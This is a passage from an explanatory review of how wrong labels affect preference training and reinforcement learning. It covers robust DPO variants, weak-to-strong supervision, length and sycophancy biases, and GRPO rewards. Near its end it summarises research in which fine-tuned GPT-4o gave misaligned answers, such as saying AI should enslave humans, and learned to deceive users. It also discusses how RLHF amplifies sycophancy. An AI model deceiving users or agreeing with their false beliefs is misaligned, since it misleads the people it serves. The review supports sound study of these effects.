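| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO performed no worse as more labels were flipped, but they were not good at finding the flipped pairs. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have. One reason may be that it subtracts the average margin, so once most margins are positive, a pair whose label the policy mildly agrees with can fall below the average and look flipped. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the correctly labelled ones.

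PLC-DPO performed well without locating the flips, so its benefit probably comes from something more general, such as preventing the policy from becoming too confident about any label. Conservative DPO also limits confidence but did worse than plain DPO, so how a loss limits confidence must matter. PLC-DPO keeps the plain DPO loss at the start of training and for pairs it cannot classify, whereas conservative DPO smooths every label from the first step.

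No method could reliably identify every flip from one label per pair. RW-DPO's paper proves that if half of the labels are flipped, even someone who knew the true preference probabilities would misjudge whether a given label was flipped at a rate of at least

1/(1 + e^|d|),

where d is the pair's true margin. That is 10% for a pair on which 90% of labellers agree and 40% for a pair on which 60% agree. The paper also proves that RW-DPO finds the detectable flips in a linear model, but the settings it used for the language model fall outside that proof. With those settings, RW-DPO reduced the weight of suspicious pairs without reversing them.

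### Why papers rank the methods differently

Three losses appear often enough to compare across papers. The table shows how many points each added to plain DPO's win rate.

| Source | Dataset and model | Flips | Conservative | Robust | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | None added | −2.9 | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 40%, random | −3.3 | +4.5 | +12.7 |
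| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* | HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 40%, random | +1.1 | +14.6 | +11.8 |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* | UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | None added | −2.3 | +6.7 | +0.4 |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30%, random | −4.6 | +5.5 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 40%, by rule | +22.2 | +27.3 | – |
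| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 40%, by rule | +2.7 | −6.6 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 40%, by rule | 0.0 | −0.2 | – |

Robust DPO beat plain DPO in every test with random flips, and conservative DPO hardly helped in any of them. When the flips followed a rule, robust DPO's results ranged from a large gain to a loss. Its correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which was not true in those tests.

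The gains are not directly comparable because the papers measure win rates against different opponents: the starting model, the dataset's chosen responses, or a policy trained without added flips. They also set ε differently. UDPO's paper searched for the best setting of each method, while RW-DPO's paper gave both older methods the true rate of added flips. That rate is too low if the original labels also contain errors.

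Training time also affects the comparison. In RW-DPO's experiment, plain, conservative and robust DPO were within about a point of one another after one epoch. After two epochs with added flips, the average win rate was 40.7% for plain DPO, 36.8% for conservative DPO and 45.3% for robust DPO. A developer who stops early may gain little by choosing between these three losses.

Win rates also depend on the judge. In the main evaluation of *PLC-DPO*, without added label flips, its Qwen2.5-7B policy won 76.9% of comparisons with plain DPO on the Vicuna prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it won 61.3%, and ROPO's win rate fell from 71.9% to 55.0%. PLC-DPO still came first, but its lead over plain DPO shrank by more than half. The same paper reports scores for a method called "rDPO", but the work it cites for that method is about controlling response length, so the scores may not be for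 robust DPO.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% with 40% flipped, although its accuracy on test pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Random flips add no information about which responses are better, so the rise probably reflects chance or a side effect that the judge happened to favour. The policy's measured distance from its starting point was slightly smaller than plain DPO's, so the result does not simply reflect a larger move from that point.

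Most of these tests flip labels at random, which favours losses that give less weight to labels the policy contradicts. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) also flipped labels by response length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO ranked 64.2% of test pairs correctly and plain DPO 62.9%. With 20% flipped by length, Dr. DPO ranked 49.2% correctly and plain DPO 54.3%, and with 40% flipped by length the gap grew to seven points. A policy can learn to prefer short responses early in training. Dr. DPO then gives the biased labels, which agree with the policy, more weight than the correct labels that contradict it.

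## Does it matter which labels are wrong?

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can train very different models, because a model can learn some kinds of error as easily as it learns the task. Random errors usually do the least harm, because they have no pattern for the model to learn. Errors do more harm when they are concentrated in a part of the data that the model can recognise, or when they are mistakes made by another model that the trained model can imitate.

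### Six label sets with the same accuracy

The most direct test comes from research on weak supervision, in which a less capable model or person labels the training data for a more capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. They first fine-tuned a small language model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. Their main measure is

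performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

Students nearly always outperformed the weaker models that labelled their training data. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 text-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and their own accuracy when trained on correct labels. When the labels were preferences between ChatGPT responses, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

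To find out how much the kind of error mattered, Burns and colleagues made five more sets of labels for each classification task by flipping just enough of the correct labels to match the weak supervisor's error rate.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The small model's own mistakes |
| Random | Examples chosen at random |
| Longest prompts | The longest examples, in characters |
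| Shortest prompts | The shortest examples, in characters |
| Ceiling model unsure | Examples on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Ceiling model sure | Examples that the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

The recovered gap varied greatly between these sets, even though their labels were equally accurate. Students generalised well from labels with random flips, so Burns and colleagues consider random flips a poor stand-in for human mistakes.

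Students trained on randomly flipped labels often improved throughout training and did not learn the errors, while those trained on the weak supervisor's labels often improved at first and then began to reproduce its mistakes. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect.

The decline in accuracy with a weak supervisor's labels resembles memorisation in image classifiers but has a different cause. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not seen any example twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that also applied to new examples.

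### Mistakes that a student can copy

Burns and colleagues also made the wrong labels easier to predict without changing the labels themselves. They added the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could match its training labels by repeating one word. The average share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

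A simpler test used linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal features for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. Trained on those answers, the student barely improved on the supervisor. When the labels instead had random errors at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

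They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features filtered out the random flips but learned the supervisor's own errors, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips were added.

Noisy held-out labels are a poor measure of a student model's accuracy when the student can copy the errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly. If its mistakes are random, the student can best predict its labels on new questions by answering correctly, which matches 70% of them. If the student can copy the mistakes, it can match 100% of the labels while its true accuracy falls to 70%. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is therefore a sign that the student has learned the errors. Burns and colleagues often observed this level of agreement.

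For the same reason, it is hard to know when to stop training. On the text tasks, stopping at the point that scored best on correct labels recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point with the weak labels gave only about a third of that gain. With symmetric noise, however, a fall in true accuracy also lowers accuracy measured on noisy held-out labels.

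Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with an auxiliary confidence loss, which strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like the flip-aware losses for preference training, it works only if the model tends to be right when it disagrees with a label. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It recovered only about 5% of the gap on average when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

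Larger student models reproduced fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit those mistakes. This may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so a highly capable one may predict human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes.

### When the wrong label is the most common one

Patterned errors differ from random ones partly because they can be concentrated in one group of similar examples and outnumber the correct labels there, even if they are rare overall. Random flips leave the correct label in the majority in every large group of similar examples.

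Suppose 20% of the labels in a yes/no task are wrong, every example has one correct answer, and a classifier has enough data to learn the most common label in each part of the data.

| Where the errors fall | Error rate of the labels there | Classifier's overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all examples | 20% | 0% |
| Evenly across half of the examples | 40% | 0% |
| Evenly across just under 40% of the examples | Just over 50% | Just under 40% |
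| On every example in one 20% group | 100% | 20% |

The same error rate can therefore do no harm or produce a classifier with almost twice as many errors as its training labels. The worst case is a group in which the wrong label is only slightly more common than the correct one, because the classifier then gets the whole group wrong when just over half of its labels are wrong. The last row matches the result that Drory and colleagues got on MNIST when they mislabelled whole clusters of similar images.

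A classifier can learn label errors as a pattern only if it can recognise the group of examples they affect. If a random 20% of the examples are mislabelled, nothing distinguishes them from the rest, so the classifier can reproduce those errors only by memorising the examples one at a time.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to many classes. If the errors in a class are spread evenly over s wrong classes, the correct label stays the most common up to an error rate of s/(s + 1). This formula gives the earlier limits of 50% for one wrong class and 90% for nine, and a limit of 67% for two. The same reasoning fits Rolnick and colleagues' results with uneven noise on MNIST.

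When wrong labels reverse the majority label for a group of examples, the classifier loses more accuracy the clearer those examples were. If the correct answer has probability p, a classifier that switches to the other answer loses 2p − 1 in accuracy on that group. The loss is 10 percentage points for near ties with p = 55% and 98 points for clear cases with p = 99%.

Oyen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they varied where label errors fell in a small neural network's training data. The data were artificial and two-dimensional, with up to ten overlapping classes and 100 training examples per class. The most harmful errors gave the most plausible wrong label to examples whose class was clear, far from the true boundaries between classes. These errors lowered accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. Evenly spread errors did little harm until the noise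 rate approached the threshold for the number of classes.

This also helps explain why Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of preference noise. Their random flips, erratic labeller and faulty reward model all erred less than half the time whenever one response was better than the other. Most labels therefore favoured the better response at every level of difficulty, so no group of pairs trained the policy to prefer the worse one. The argument doesn't explain why the three kinds of noise did such similar amounts of harm.

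### Flipping clear or ambiguous preferences

Wu found that it mattered a lot which preference pairs had their labels flipped. In two further experiments, Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the highest reward margins or the 30% with the lowest. People and AI judges seem more likely to mislabel low-margin pairs. In another experiment, Wu told language models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, and the models were more likely to accept this if their original preference was weak.

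The table shows how far the reward model based on DeBERTa then departed from the model trained without flips.

| Training labels flipped | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|
| 30%, random | 20.4% |
| 30%, highest margins | 23% |
| 30%, lowest margins | 40% |
| 50%, random | 43.7% |

Flipping the lowest-margin pairs did almost as much damage as flipping 50% of labels at random, which is equivalent to replacing every label with a coin toss. It nearly eliminated the average margin of both DeBERTa and the larger Gemma model, while flipping the highest-margin pairs left most of it intact. The two targeted experiments flipped the same number of labels, so the results conflict with Gao and colleagues' suggestion that only the noise rate matters.

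The majority argument explains why targeted flips can behave differently from the noise Gao and colleagues added, because Wu reversed every label in the selected group. But it predicts the opposite ranking, since reversing all the labels on the lowest-margin pairs should change little if those labels are close to random.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Correctly labelled close pairs do have larger gradients than clear ones, but flipping a label at margin m replaces a gradient of σ(−m) in one direction with one of σ(m) in the other. The total change is 1 at every margin, so flipping a close pair disturbs training no more than flipping a clear one.

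The result might depend on how Wu defined the margin when choosing the pairs. The paper's formula gives a signed margin, which is negative when the reward model scores the response labeled worse above the one labeled better. The lowest-margin pairs would then be those where the worse-labeled response leads by the most. But Wu describes these pairs as ambiguous, which suggests the margin is the absolute difference between the scores, so that the lowest-margin pairs are those with the closest scores. Wu does not say which definition applies, or which model supplied the scores.

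A rough calculation can test both. Suppose the clean model agrees with 67% of the training labels before any flips and its signed margins are normally distributed. The 67% is close to DeBERTa's accuracy on the test pairs. The table shows how many labels would agree with the clean model after each kind of flip.

| 30% of pairs flipped | Signed margin | Absolute margin |
|---|---|---|
| Highest margins | 37% | 48% |
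| Random | 57% | 57% |
| Lowest margins | 97% | 64% |

Under the signed definition, flipping the lowest-margin pairs would remove almost every disagreement between the labels and the clean model, so a new model trained on those labels should rank pairs much as the clean one did. Flipping the lowest-margin pairs under the absolute definition would barely change how often the labels and the clean model agree. Flipping the highest-margin pairs should do far more damage under either definition, and under the signed one it should train the model to rank the worse response higher.

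Other researchers, including Wang and colleagues, have flipped low-margin pairs to improve their data. *RLTHF* trains a reward model on AI-generated labels and sorts the training pairs by signed margin. The labels agree less often with human preferences towards the bottom of the list. The method flips the labels at the very bottom without human review and sends the pairs just above them to human labellers.

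Wu's results would fit both definitions better if the two experiments were swapped, but nothing in the paper shows that they were. An unreported detail of how Wu selected the pairs could also explain the mismatch. Until someone repeats the test, the results are good evidence that it matters which labels are flipped, but weak evidence that flips on ambiguous pairs are the harmful ones.

### Why a student inherits some errors and corrects others

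Counting majorities requires deciding which examples are similar, and that depends on the student. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give an example in which a simple rule labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A student that counts words can fit these labels perfectly by giving weight to only those two words, so it inherits every mistake. A student that works from a summary of each review's meaning can't easily single out two words. To call a glowing review negative because it mentions a horrible villain, it would also have to call many similar, correctly labelled reviews negative.

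Lang and colleagues make this precise with neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. They assume the student usually gives an example and its neighbours the same answer, and that correctly labelled examples have enough mislabelled neighbours. They call this second property expansion and measure it with a number c. If the student is right on a sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples must include at least c times that share of the mislabelled examples.

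Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and c is 0.8. If a student correctly answers 95% of the correctly labelled examples, and treats all their neighbours the same way, it must also correctly answer at least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the mislabelled ones. Its overall error is then at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 24% = 8.8%, less than half the labels' 20% error rate.

Their theorem bounds the student's error when it fits the weak labels reasonably well. For a student that always treats neighbours alike,

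true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the share of wrong labels. Without any assumption about neighbours, the last term would be α, so a larger c gives a stronger guarantee. A student that sometimes treats neighbours differently incurs an additional penalty.

In the experiment, the rule labeled each IMDb film review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared in it more often. The student was a linear classifier trained on features from a pretrained text encoder. The last column shows the student's worst result in five training runs.

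| Reviews | Estimated c | Wrong labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but did not reduce the net number of errors on positive ones. The positive reviews had fewer helpful neighbours and more wrong labels, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It shows that the same student can filter out some of a supervisor's mistakes and inherit others.

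Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate exactly what gets through for a simpler kind of student. The labels are numbers, the loss is the squared error, and the student can learn only certain patterns, as when training adjusts just the last layer of a model. With unlimited data, the student keeps the part of each label that fits those patterns and discards the rest. Its squared error is therefore

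student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

where A is the part of the true answer that the student cannot represent. It would make that error even with perfect labels.

Their smallest example has two directions. The student can learn anything along the horizontal direction and nothing along the vertical one. The vertical part of the true answer has a squared size of 2, so A = 2. The supervisor's errors have an average squared size of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, for a total of 5.

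| | Larger error is vertical | Larger error is horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Error the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Error it would make with perfect labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's squared error | 3 | 6 |

The student does better than its supervisor in the first case and worse in the second. A different split between the directions could give the student any error from 2 to 7.

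Random errors do little harm to such a student because almost none of their variation fits the patterns it can learn. In ordinary least-squares regression with k adjustable weights and n training examples, the fitted answers retain, on average, k/n of the variance of independent random errors. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, that is 1%. But a supervisor's mistakes may fit the student's patterns almost completely, and then more examples won't remove them.

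So a less accurate supervisor can be a better teacher. In one of Li and Cai's constructions, with numbers filled in, the first supervisor has a squared error of 10.1, of which the student can represent only 0.1. The second has a squared error of 1.1, of which the student can represent 1.0. The second supervisor has about a ninth of the first's error, but a student trained on its labels inherits ten times as much error as one trained on the first's.

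A supervisor's accuracy still partly predicts its value to the student. Li and Cai found a rank correlation of 0.70 between the two in an artificial collection of supervisors when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when errors were structured. All their experiments are synthetic, and their formulas do not cover full fine-tuning of a language model, where the patterns a student can represent change during training.

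A developer who collects more unlabelled examples still cannot find out from them which errors a student will inherit. Li and Cai construct a case in which the same inputs and the same weak labels are compatible with two sets of true answers. The squared error of a student trained on the first supervisor's labels is 1 point higher than the supervisor's under one set and 3 points lower under the other.

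A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose how much weight to give each supervisor's labels when combining them. With m supervisors, n correct labels and plentiful unlabelled examples, the student's expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible weighting by at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² is an upper limit on the average squared size of a correct label for any input. The bound grows with the number of supervisors but not with the size of the student.

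## What happens when the wrong labels share a pattern?

When wrong labels share a pattern, the model learns the pattern along with the task, because nothing in the training loss separates the two. Adding more labels from the same source does not remove the pattern, and reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias into a strong one. The best-studied examples are biases toward long responses and toward responses that agree with the user (sycophancy).

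### Why more labels do not help

Suppose labellers judge quality fairly but also give each response half a point for every extra 100 words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose A over B with probability

σ(quality lead + 0.5 × length lead in hundreds of words).

A reward model trained on unlimited labels from these people learns exactly this sum. A response that is one point better but 300 words shorter than another scores half a point lower, and labellers choose it only 38% of the time. If 1,000 pairs are enough to estimate the length bonus to within 0.1, 100,000 pairs narrow that to 0.01, but the estimate converges to 0.5 rather than zero.

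Asking several people about each pair makes a shared bias towards longer responses worse. A single labeller picks the longer, worse response 62% of the time, and a majority of three picks it 68% of the time. Voting removes errors that differ between labellers but reinforces the ones they share. Test labels from the same people have the same bias, so they do not reveal it.

### Labels that favour a length

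A small amount of biased data can be enough to degrade a policy. Cho and colleagues compared random label flips with flips that favour shorter responses, training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's preference data with plain DPO and with their own method, GAPO. The table shows how often each policy ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
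|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point, while flipping 10% based on length lowered it by almost twelve. DPO's accuracy was slightly higher with 20% flipped than with 10%, so chance probably affects the individual figures, but training on any of the biased datasets left its accuracy close to that of random guessing.

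GAPO tests how fragile each pair's margin is. It shifts the policy's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most. This helped at low rates of biased flips, but at 40% GAPO did no better than DPO. Dr. DPO did well at 10%, scoring 62.1%, but did worse than plain DPO at higher rates.

### Tracing biased labels

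In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) added much smaller biases to 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For the length bias, they took a fifth of the pairs and marked the longer response as the better one, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For the sycophancy bias, two language models rated how sycophantic each response was. The researchers then reversed labels where the chosen response was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one, which changed 4.17% of all labels. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on each dataset.

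The table shows the sycophancy results, split by which kind of response the test label favoured. The last two rows show the results after the researchers reversed the labels that looked most harmful.

| Training labels | Less sycophantic response is better | More sycophantic response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| 4.17% reversed to favour sycophancy | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Biased set, 4.17% most suspicious reversed | 62.0% | 69.3% |
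| Biased set, 6.26% most suspicious reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% |

The bias lowered accuracy by seven points on pairs where the better response was the less sycophantic one and had no effect on the other pairs. An average over all the pairs would have shown a drop only about half as large. But the first column covers only 171 pairs, so the drop there amounts to 12 pairs.

The length results are harder to interpret because the reward model had learned almost nothing about the quality of these responses even from the original labels. It preferred the shorter response in 58.5% of the pairs where the shorter one was better and 58.2% of the pairs where it was worse. The biased labels shifted the model in the expected direction, lowering its overall preference for the shorter response from 58% to 53%.

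To find suspicious labels, Min and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a trusted set of pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's loss),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set. To look for length bias, the researchers used trusted pairs in which the shorter response was better.

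Given one biased and one unbiased pair, this score ranked the biased one as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. The other scoring methods tested reached at most 62%. But a threshold that caught 80% of the length-biased labels would also flag a third of the unbiased ones. Because biased labels were rare, about six in seven flagged labels would be unbiased.

The evidence that reversing labels helps is also partly circular, because the same test pairs were used to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the improvement. A check on Anthropic's original labels is more convincing. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Excluding another 18 random pairs that they called ties, the random sample has an error rate of 16%, within the range that seemed plausible for this dataset.

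As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to find biased labels, although the score for detecting length bias fell from 80% to 62% when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2. If someone already suspects a bias, a small set of pairs chosen to expose it can therefore reveal biased labels that thousands more ordinary labels cannot.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A reward model that scores agreement with the user slightly higher than correction can produce a policy that agrees most of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

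As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the drift penalty. Adding up the replies of each kind gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ the average over its corrections. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

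Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points more than every correction. On the Bradley–Terry scale, labellers would then choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees with the false belief.

| Penalty β | Starting model agrees 20% of the time | Starting model agrees 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 13% |
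| 0.05 | 93% | 53% |

Labellers who are nearly indifferent can thus produce a policy that almost always agrees with false beliefs. The reward model captures their slight preference accurately, but the policy amplifies it by searching for the highest score. If the starting model rarely agrees with false beliefs, there is much less to amplify, unless the penalty is very weak.

When the penalty is strong, only the average reward of each kind of reply matters, but as it weakens, the highest-scoring replies come to dominate, which can reverse the effect of training. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreeing replies then average 1 and corrections 0.03, so training with a strong penalty makes agreement more common. Once the penalty's strength, β, falls below about 0.44, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing replies, and training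 makes agreement less common.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the labels. For each pair of an agreeing reply and a correction, they use the log-odds log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing reply. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the average of these log-odds equals how much more reward agreeing replies get than corrections, on average.

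Labellers can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons while the reward favours corrections. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, labellers prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours corrections. When the labels do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is guaranteed to favour agreement only if the average log-odds exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's prediction error.

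Balancing the topics in a dataset does not remove this bias. Labellers who favour agreement will prefer replies that endorse a claim when the user believes it and replies that reject it when the user doesn't. The reward model can therefore learn to reward agreement even from a dataset that covers both sides of every dispute equally.

The researchers tested three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to choose the best of N replies, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often as N increased on those questions, and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts.

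This is better evidence that the reward affects behaviour than that the labels affect the reward, which they proved but did not measure. They also used different instructions to produce the two kinds of reply, so the reward models may have responded partly to a more encouraging style. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so the size of the overall effect depends on which questions users ask. However, a policy trained with PPO agreed with false beliefs more often than its starting model.

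If developers can detect agreement reliably, they can subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing reply whenever that quantity is positive. This keeps agreement at its starting level and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. In the example above, the deduction is 0.2 points at every β. This approach is difficult because training against the detector would also exploit its mistakes.

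### Where shared errors come from

Labellers may favour replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions make labels more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Even when labellers have no firm opinion and make up their minds on the spot, anything that influences them all in the same way will leave a pattern in the labels.

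Wu tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. The workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the answer they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet.

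The result is weaker evidence about training labels than it may seem, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labelling system would already have recorded the worker's real preference. Some workers probably noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment mainly suggests that asking labellers to review or justify their choices will catch few errors, and it does not show that those errors are biased in any direction.

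*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* offers evidence that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. It splits the annotators of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, into two halves by how consistently they rated similar prompts. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If their inconsistency were only random noise around the same opinions, removing them would have left the average roughly unchanged.

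One annotator rated a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But consistent ratings don't always reflect sound judgement. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. Age, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not use them to screen annotators in advance.

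Software can also produce patterned errors. The AI ratings described in *UltraFeedback* (2023) include an overall score for each response and scores for separate aspects of quality. While sorting the responses by score, staff at Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, noticed that some top-rated responses were poor and came with negative written critiques. According to the bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with high scores such as 8 or 10.

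Such a bug is especially harmful because it reverses the clearest comparisons. According to Wu, correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. This doesn't mean the flip rate was nearly 50%, since each prompt has four responses and the new favourite may be only slightly better than the old one. dvsrepo reports that early experiments with a different score produced a better model, but the fix may not account for all of the improvement because the new score also changes how the dataset measures quality.

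More ratings from the same program would have contained the same bug. People found it by reading the responses next to their scores.

### Wrong answers that change unrelated behaviour

Training a language model on wrong answers in one task can also affect how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans.

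The insecure code alone did not cause this, since the same kind of code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a security class. The harmful examples implied that the assistant deceives its users, and the model seems to have learned this. Most of the open models in the study showed a much weaker effect than GPT-4o.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of deliberately wrong answers in training data on subjects such as health and law. Misaligned behaviour appeared only once that share reached a threshold, which was between 25% and 75% depending on the subject. The researchers also found a feature inside the model associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. Further training on a few hundred good examples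 largely reversed the misalignment.

These thresholds do not apply directly to ordinary label noise. The wrong answers in these experiments were all consistent with the same kind of assistant, while careless mistakes are varied and their effects probably generalize less.

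## Does reinforcement learning tolerate wrong answer keys?

Models trained with reinforcement learning usually lose only a few points of accuracy when a moderate share of the answer key is wrong. The loss grows with that share, and most corrections tested so far help little when the errors are realistic. Early studies overstated the method's robustness, partly because the models they used can improve in training even when the rewards carry no information.

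### How a wrong key changes an update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on questions, such as maths problems, that have stored answers. The policy writes several responses to each question, and a program called a checker compares each final answer with the stored one. Training then makes the matching responses more likely and the others less likely. RLVR requires no preference pairs, but the stored answers are labels too, and some are wrong.

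The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. It then computes an advantage, which sets how hard training pushes the policy towards or away from that response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the right answer is 12, and a group of eight responses contains five 12s, two 15s and one 9. The table shows the advantages under different errors. The last column is the average reward of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones.

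| Rewards | Each 12 | Each 15 | The 9 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 | 1 |
| Key says 15 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| Key says 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight rewards reversed | −0.77 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −1 |
| One correct response's reward reversed | +0.60 on average | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |

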